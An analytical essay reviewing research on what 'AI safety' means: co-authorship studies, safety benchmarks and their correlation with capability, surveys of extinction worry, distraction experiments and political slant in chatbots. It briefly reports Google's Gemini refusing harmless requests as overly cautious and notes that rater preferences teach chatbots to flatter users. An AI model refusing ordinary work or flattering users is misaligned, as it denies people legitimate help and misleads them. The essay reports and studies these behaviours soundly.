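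The search terms explain part of this result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers about noise. None of the terms referred to fairness, bias or discrimination, so the database search would find a paper on unfair lending only if the paper also used a word like "safe" or "robust". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out most preprints and all the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. It therefore probably undercounts research on both extinction and social harms.

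The review is still good evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who works on AI safety is working on extinction. But it mostly documents the first broadening of the term, to include ordinary accidents, and provides little evidence about the later one, to include social harms.

A paper's subject also doesn't show why someone wrote it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from 11 papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase. David Krueger says people worried about extinction promoted such examples to make their concern respectable. If he is right, some research on everyday accidents was also meant to prevent extinction, but counting papers by subject can't confirm or refute his claim.

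### Who writes papers with whom

If researchers treated social harms and catastrophic risks as one subject, the same people would often work on both. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such people in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance technology". A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442.

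A paper counted as "safety" if it contained only safety keywords, "ethics" if it contained only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it contained both. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers, or 9.5% of the total.

Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the share of collaborations that join two researchers from the same group. Suppose that, of ten pairs of co-authors, five pair two safety researchers, three pair two ethics researchers, and two pair one of each. Eight of the ten pairs match, so homophily is 80%. If people chose partners at random from two groups of equal size, it would be about 50%.

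Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1%. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. (The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields counts against each of them but only once in the total.)

These figures probably exaggerate the separation, because the labels come from the same papers as the collaborations. If two colleagues write two papers together about biased hiring software, both are labelled ethics researchers because of those papers, and their collaboration then counts as evidence that ethics researchers work mostly with each other. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the similarity that shared papers create between co-authors' labels.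 A fairer test would label each co-author using only the papers written without the other.

The two camps are also less distinct than the 83.1% figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists. The matching collaborations probably include people with mixed records, although Roytburg and Miller describe them as being between people who work exclusively in one field. A paper written jointly by a safety author and an ethics author would give at least one of them a mixed record, so the 16.9% of collaborations that crossed the divide must involve such people. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned them to one camp or the other.

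Roytburg and Miller's most dramatic claim is that very few people connect safety and ethics research. To test this, they found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. (The paper's abstract refers to 5% of "papers", but the result is about authors.) But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. The best-connected authors would link almost any two groups of researchers, perhaps because they run large laboratories, so the concentration is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

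The distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

The method also assumes that there are two camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the stereotypes, in which one side cares about inequality and considers AI overhyped while the other cares about extinction and believes the hype. It argues that real people combine these opinions in many ways. Someone might expect AI to do most jobs soon but doubt that it could escape human control. Sorting papers with two lists of keywords will miss such combinations.

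Even a perfect measure of the separation between two groups of researchers would not show that the separation is harmful. Cardiologists and dermatologists, for example, seldom write papers together, and this harms few patients. Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism" and recommend shared conferences and benchmarks, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini want shared venues. To support their recommendation, Roytburg and Miller would need evidence that the separation does harm, such as two groups unknowingly solving the same problem. They also left out citations, which they considered a noisy measure, so they cannot tell whether people who never write together still read one another's work.

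### Does a "safety" score measure safety?

The word "safety" can also cover different things in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If they don't, a company could safetywash just by training a larger model and advertising its higher "safety" score.

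The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They ran the models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and combined the results using the statistical weighting that showed the largest differences between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

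| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used to study scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer (a measure of alignment) | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
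| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Tests of scalable oversight and alignment, two topics important to people worried about extinction, were among the most closely tied, while most of the bias tests were not closely tied. These results do not fit the suspicion that safetywashing comes mainly from adding social harms to "safety". Most of the team, including the senior author, Dan Hendrycks, belong to the Center for AI Safety, which published a well-known statement on extinction risk in 2023, so the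 criticism came partly from people who worry about extinction themselves.

But bias tests can also mislead. The benchmark BBQ includes some questions that can't be answered from the facts given, such as which of two job applicants is forgetful, and others that can. The first kind can reveal stereotyping, while the second mostly tests reading comprehension, and scores on it had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the second kind as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had presented those questions only as a comparison.

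A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. A self-driving system that becomes more competent overall will probably crash less often. But Ren and colleagues argue that such a property will improve anyway as models do, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist or get worse. WMDP measures a problem that gets worse, because more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon.

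Deciding what counts as safer also requires a value judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the older GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but someone might judge it less safe because it could help to design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. Neither model's score shows how to weigh that danger against GPT-5's usefulness.

Ren and colleagues suggest three sources of safetywashing: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people assume that anything a safety team publishes is safety research. All three are plausible, but a correlation between two rankings is not evidence for any of them. A researcher might have chosen TruthfulQA because they sincerely believed it measured honesty.

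### Different tests, different winners

Two follow-up studies from 2026 found that even tests with similar names can give conflicting results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the safety benchmarks under seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

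Anthony Aguirre's advice to use precise names is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because replacing "safety" with "bias" would still leave one word covering several different things. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, since two valid tests might measure different aspects of bias. So a company that reports a bias score should say which test it used and what it covers.

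*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. The AgentHarm benchmark gives models harmful multi-step tasks. R-Judge gives them records of what agents did and asks them to judge whether the behaviour was unsafe. Of 18 models, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

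One reason may be that AgentHarm gives a model a better safety score the less of a harmful task it completes, whether it refuses or simply fails. An incompetent agent can therefore look safe. R-Judge has a different weakness. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score would be

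2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69,

which is better than five of the 21 models with valid results, although the program cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can easily mislead. Among seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to be worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and those tested by Ren and colleagues are older, so the exact correlations may not hold for today's models. The scoring flaw in R-Judge, however, would affect a model of any age because it follows from arithmetic.

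### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Whether the term "AI safety" hides disagreements of fact, as critics charge, depends on what people disagree about. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* suggests that the camps differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. If so, much of their disagreement is about facts.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested this kind of claim on nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with AI researchers and technology executives. Two language models separately extracted each guest's arguments about the effects of AI, and a third compared the results with the source and produced a final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances.

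The models broke each argument into premises of five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic, including people who had never met, and searched for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves and thinks there may be no second chance after a failure.

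Their disagreement is typical of the podcast's debate on extinction. On average, 40.1% of a pair's root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts and 19.0% about present facts. All three are disagreements of fact in the ordinary sense, and together they make up about 85% of the total. Only 11.1% were about values. In arguments over jobs, 6.7% were about values and nearly half were about forecasts.

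About a third of the disagreements about AI companions were about values. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that talking to an AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from a machine was what people want from company. Koçak and colleagues had relatively few arguments to compare on this topic, so they could not rule out that values featured more heavily than expected by chance. In about three-quarters of the pairs of supposedly opposing arguments on companionship, one person could consistently hold both conclusions, compared with only 18% of the pairs on extinction.

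This supports the charge that a shared label can hide a large factual disagreement, since LeCun and Yampolskiy could both say they favour AI safety. It also suggests that critics who call advocacy about extinction risk an ideology overlook most of what its opponents on the podcast dispute.

The study shows much less about how people rank different harms, because it compares opinions only within a topic. Park and Quinn, the two invented officials, disagreed about how many unfair loan refusals are as bad as a death. Koçak and colleagues never pair an argument about extinction with one about lending, so such a disagreement would not appear in their results. Values could therefore matter a great deal when people divide a budget, even if they matter little when people argue about extinction.

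The percentages are also approximate. Fridman's guests do not represent everyone who works on AI, let alone the public. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover how the models later classified the disagreements.

Factual disagreements can still be hard to settle. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and others had experts with opposing views on AI risk work together for months. That project also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals, but their opinions hardly converged.

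## Survey experiments and opinion studies

Jack Stilgoe's complaint that existential risk "sucks all the oxygen out of the room" assumes that attention is limited, so people who hear more about extinction will care less about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out this distraction argument premise by premise and questions whether talk of extinction causes the effects critics blame on it. For example, investment in AI and concern about extinction both grew after the release of ChatGPT, but the release could have caused both. An experiment can separate the effect of the warnings from other causes, because the researchers decide who hears them.

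### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All three samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

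Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, along with the opening lines of the articles. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi added these questions because ratings of "capability" might mix likelihood with impact.

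The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
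|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if headlines never changed anyone's opinion, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

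The only effect in the table that passes the threshold after the adjustment is an increase in concern, the opposite of what distraction would produce. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the threshold. The third study, which was larger and partly meant to check such results, found a slight rise. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

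This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a small one. The third study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that its result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the findings, therefore goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

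The design also doesn't test whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of other harms, which is part of what critics fear. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group shows the effect of adding extinction warnings to what people already know. But a newspaper has limited space, and its article about extinction may replace one about biased lending. The ratings don't make people choose between dangers either, because someone can give every danger nine out of ten. The first two studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the main test of distraction uses the ratings.

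The participants had also lived through months of news about extinction warnings in 2023. If those warnings had already distracted people, five more headlines might not have made much difference. The experiments tested extinction warnings on their own, and the effect might be different if the speaker added, as Max Tegmark did, that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms.

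### Hearings and budgets

An experiment on the public, however well designed, could not show whether legislators or funders neglect present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between public attitudes and institutional priorities when it weighs Hoes and Gilardi's results against Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because an institution's priorities can change even if no one becomes less concerned about bias.

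Suppose a hypothetical parliamentary committee holds ten days of hearings on AI each year, eight on social harms and two on extinction. After reading some alarming articles, its members become more worried about extinction but no less worried about social harms. If they still have only ten days, they might now spend six on social harms and four on extinction. A survey of the members' concerns would show no distraction from social harms, even though hearings on them had fallen by a quarter.

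The same articles could help people who worry about social harms. If the alarm persuaded the committee to hold 20 days of hearings, divided in the new proportions, social harms would get 12 days, four more than before. So the answer depends on whether warnings about extinction increase the total time and money for AI or only change how institutions divide it. Hearing schedules and budgets can help researchers find out which happens, but showing headlines to survey participants cannot.

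Warnings of extinction might instead attract too little attention, which would be a problem for campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about harms to everyday life, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy organisations, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works. But if they are right, existential risk may be taking up less attention than Stilgoe thinks.

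### What worries AI researchers

Stilgoe has since co-written *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. In an earlier survey by AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. The two teams asked very different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

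| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2023 | 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI preprints |
| Responses used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate, by their own count | 15% | 7.6% |
| Question | The probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
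| Result | A median of 5%, or 10% in one version of the question | 3% named existential risk |

The results are compatible. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction but is certain that AI will spread misinformation might well name misinformation as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for only one worry, so their question cannot show how many researchers are worried about extinction at all. A median probability does not show what researchers think governments should do first.

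The 3% figure for existential risk also gives less support to a focus on social harms than it may seem to. Researchers could name only one danger, and the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy, while another 4.0% named alignment and control. If 3% makes existential risk a fringe concern, then bias is nearly as marginal at 4.5%. The more sensible conclusion is that no single danger dominates researchers' answers.

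Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts asked researchers for forecasts as though researchers had privileged knowledge of the future, and so hid the researchers' uncertainty. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, puts O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate at 4% rather than 7.6% in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Both figures are defensible. Of the people invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% gave the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed.

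With response rates this low, people who answer may differ from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one of the critical responses to AI Impacts' 5% median, and people who fear extinction may have been keener to take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Committed campaigners therefore probably didn't produce the result, but the estimate could still be inaccurate.

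AI Impacts also asked about social harms, including misinformation, inequality and AI that strengthens authoritarian rulers. Half of the respondents got these questions before any mention of extinction, so that subject could not have influenced their answers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and lists the same three harms among the risks that most concerned AI researchers.

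When experts can name several dangers, they choose from both sides of the dispute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick, from 24 areas, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and AI systems with dangerous capabilities each got 21.6%. A narrow definition of "AI safety" would exclude some of these concerns, and one limited to social harms would exclude others.

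### People who worry about everything

A list of popular worries does not show whether the same people hold each of them. Half of a group might fear only extinction and the other half only bias, or everyone might fear both a little.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked Americans eight questions about AI applications, including an AI recommending cancer treatment, threats to their job and scam calls. The answers had an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, and its usual formula lets us work back to *r*, the average correlation between two of them. If all eight questions were in the scale,

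*r* = 0.87 ÷ (8 − 7 × 0.87) = 0.46.

So people who worried about one everyday use of AI tended to worry about the others, though the correlation was far from perfect. Fear of extinction might not follow this pattern. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed two distinct factors, meaning that answers about each kind of risk clustered separately. But distinct factors can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

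In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) suggest one reason why worries about AI might reinforce each other. They studied frames, the simplified pictures people use to make sense of a complicated subject, in 57 interviews with AI professionals (held in 2021 and 2023), about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. When the professionals discussed morality, they tended to emphasise either the benefits of AI or its risks, seldom both. If that is the main division, someone who comes to see AI as dangerous may become readier to believe in other dangers.

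One interviewee, Deepak, likened today's AI companies to the British firms that bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as cloth. He feared that AI would let a few companies manipulate people as well as economies. Another, Sergio, said he would "switch off completely" on hearing words like "catastrophic". A warning about extinction could therefore make one listener more worried about AI in general and lead another to ignore the subject.

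Anthis and colleagues write that concern about one risk may amplify concern about others, but they did not test this, and their interviewees were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn. They also point out that investors who are told "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may hear only "superintelligence is coming". Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical part in the decision to found the company. If people often hear only the first half of such messages, warnings about extinction could speed up AI development and worsen the social harms that come with it, even if they never distracted anyone from those harms.

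### Which concepts the left and the right widen

Critics on the right, such as Mike Solana, see the broadening of "safety" as a habit of the left. Much psychological research on concept creep seems to fit this view, but psychologists have mostly studied concepts that the left cares about. McGrath and Haslam, for example, use questions about bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma to measure how broadly someone defines harm.

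Harper, Purser and Baguley (2023), in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, tested three concepts they expected to matter more to liberals (prejudice, bullying and trauma) and three they expected to matter more to conservatives (sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility). They surveyed 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each example fitted its concept, with examples ranging from obvious to doubtful.

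In both countries, people on each side tended to use broader definitions of the concepts that mattered to them. The median American liberal rated the examples of racism at 90.6, compared with 64.8 for the median conservative. When the question was whether acts of political protest, such as occupying a museum and forcing it to close for the day, were terrorism, the medians were 30.4 for liberals and 60.8 for conservatives. The pattern was clearer in the American sample, but that survey came four years later, so either the country or the date could explain the difference.

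There were exceptions. Liberals with strong convictions defined trauma more broadly when people experienced it firsthand, but more narrowly when it came from hearing about other people's misfortunes. They were also more willing than conservatives to call shooting a politician or bombing an army base terrorism.

Some of the ratings probably measure moral opinions as much as the breadth of a concept. For "responsibility", participants rated how far groups such as refugees or very overweight people were to blame for their situation. A conservative may blame refugees more than a liberal does, yet mean the same thing by "responsible". Harper and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe anyone's concepts widening over time, because they surveyed each person only once.

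Nobody in these surveys rated the word "safety". But if it follows the same pattern as the other concepts, a broad definition of "AI safety" would not always favour the left. A progressive official might add biased lending, and a conservative one might add chatbots showing sexual content to children or disparaging the country. This is a reason to specify which harms a safety institute covers, whoever is in power.

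### How to test whether the label divides the parties

Ordinary polls are poor evidence about whether bundling politicises AI safety. In July 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who saw the same statement in 2024. The national figure doesn't show how opinion divided by party. With two parties of equal size, it could mean that 70% of each agreed, or that 90% of one and 50% of the other did.

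Even a poll that found a wide gap between the parties in support for AI safety would not show what caused it. Republicans might support it less because the label makes them think of content moderation, or because they dislike regulation of any kind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the label and the list of harms separately.

In such an experiment, every participant would read about a proposed government institute that tests whether AI models can help with biological weapons. The researchers would randomly call its work "AI safety", "AI security" or "responsible AI". They would also tell a random half of the participants that the institute tests for discrimination and disinformation. Everyone would then say whether they supported the institute as a whole and, separately, its work on weapons.

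The second question matters most because it tests whether conservatives would come to see work against bioweapons as "woke AI", a worry raised at the White House advisory committee's meeting. Suppose the results for the bioweapons work were as follows.

| Invented result: support for the weapons work | Weapons only | Discrimination and disinformation added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
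| Democrats | 70% | 75% | +5 points |

The gap between the parties would have grown from 10 points to 25. Because the weapons work was the same in both versions, the extra 15 points would have to come from the other harms listed with it. If both parties' support stayed the same, the charge that bundling endangers unpolitical work would be much weaker, at least as a claim about voters. If the gap depended on whether the institute's work was called "safety" or "security", regardless of which harms were listed, changing the name might help more than narrowing the definition.

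An experiment with too few participants could miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point change, researchers would need about 310 people in each of the table's four cells for each label tested. Detecting an effect a third as large would require nine times as many people, or roughly 11,000 per label, which is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined.

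Voters might also have no opinion about the list until a politician gives them one. Some participants could therefore also read that a leading Republican had called the institute "woke". If only that attack widened the gap, the result would support David Krueger's view that opponents exploit the broad definition, rather than the view that the definition itself puts conservatives off.

Researchers should then repeat the experiment with people who work in government, because legislators and their staff decide what an institute may do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, so officials can be persuaded to take part. Their answers would still be only stated opinions. An official who supports work on bioweapons in a survey might cut its budget when party leaders object.

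## Tests of political slant in chatbots

Conservative complaints about "AI safety" are often complaints about chatbots. *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier, accuses AI companies of building progressive ideology into their products. It calls "safety" a smokescreen for political censorship, under a label that sounds too reasonable to oppose. Its main example is asking a chatbot whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The article complains that chatbots respond with a lecture, but does not report how often.

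Even if chatbots do lean left, the cause might be the text they learned from rather than safety work. Safety work could also push them left without anyone at the company intending it.

### How values enter a chatbot

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Timoneda (2026) describes how developers turn raw text into a chatbot. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. If someone asks it for the capital of France at this stage, it may respond with another question, such as "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers then show it thousands of questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer.

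After that, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

Values can enter at every stage. The original training text may contain more arguments for one side than for the other. The raters' guidelines have to distinguish questions with a right answer from matters of opinion, and the raters add their own judgement. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which teaches chatbots to flatter. After training, a company can add a system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) and filters that block some requests.

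Refusals also involve values. If a chatbot takes no side on abortion but condemns Nazism, somebody has decided which moral questions are settled. Most people would agree with that decision, but it is not purely technical.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the importance of traditional values as well as progressive views. These traits reflect values, but not the ones that The Dossier describes. Listing a trait doesn't guarantee that the model will show it, so tests of actual answers are better evidence.

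### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini chatbot that could create pictures of people. Users soon found that it drew racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to pictures of America's founding fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that it also drew Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. The pictures spread widely online, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

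In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for something general, such as football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range would obviously be wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted the model to refuse to draw any particular group.

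This is unusually good evidence about the cause, because the company itself blamed its tuning rather than the training data. It is poor evidence that Google wanted to enforce progressive opinion, since images of Black Nazi soldiers serve no progressive purpose. But showing a range of people by default was a choice of values. Raghavan defended it as a way to make the product work for users worldwide, in the same paragraph where he discussed tuning it to avoid violent and sexually explicit images.

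That month, a user also asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini wrote that it was up to each person to decide. The political scientist Andrew Hall uses this example in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) to argue that neutrality is the wrong aim when one answer is plainly right.

### Reward models trained on facts

Training that has little to do with politics can also produce a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

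Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of true and false statements, on subjects such as basic science, and three sizes of model, which made 12 combinations. Before training, they removed the political material, which made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

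So a left-wing lean can appear without any rule against offensive speech. This does not show that left-wing opinions are truer, because a quiz about science cannot establish how high taxes should be, and on taxes the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the wording of the true and false statements explained the lean, but this seemed likely for only one of the four collections, and they left the cause unexplained. The models in this experiment were small by today's standards.

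### Tests from 2025

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Republicans saw more slant, but because Democrats saw it too, the result is hard to dismiss as a Republican grievance. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem noticeably less slanted.

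These ratings measure how politically slanted the answers look to readers, whatever the cause. The researchers said in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they were not assessing the companies' motivations.

The companies published tests of their own that autumn. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions to emotionally charged conservative ones. One of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, then graded the answers for five faults:

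- dismissing the user's opinion
- amplifying the user's opinion
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst of OpenAI's older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed more bias in response to charged liberal prompts than to charged conservative ones.

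OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most requests have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) objected that OpenAI's five faults did not cover obvious bias, such as that in answers about which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. But an answer that unfairly blamed one party would seem to fit one of the five faults, covering only one side.

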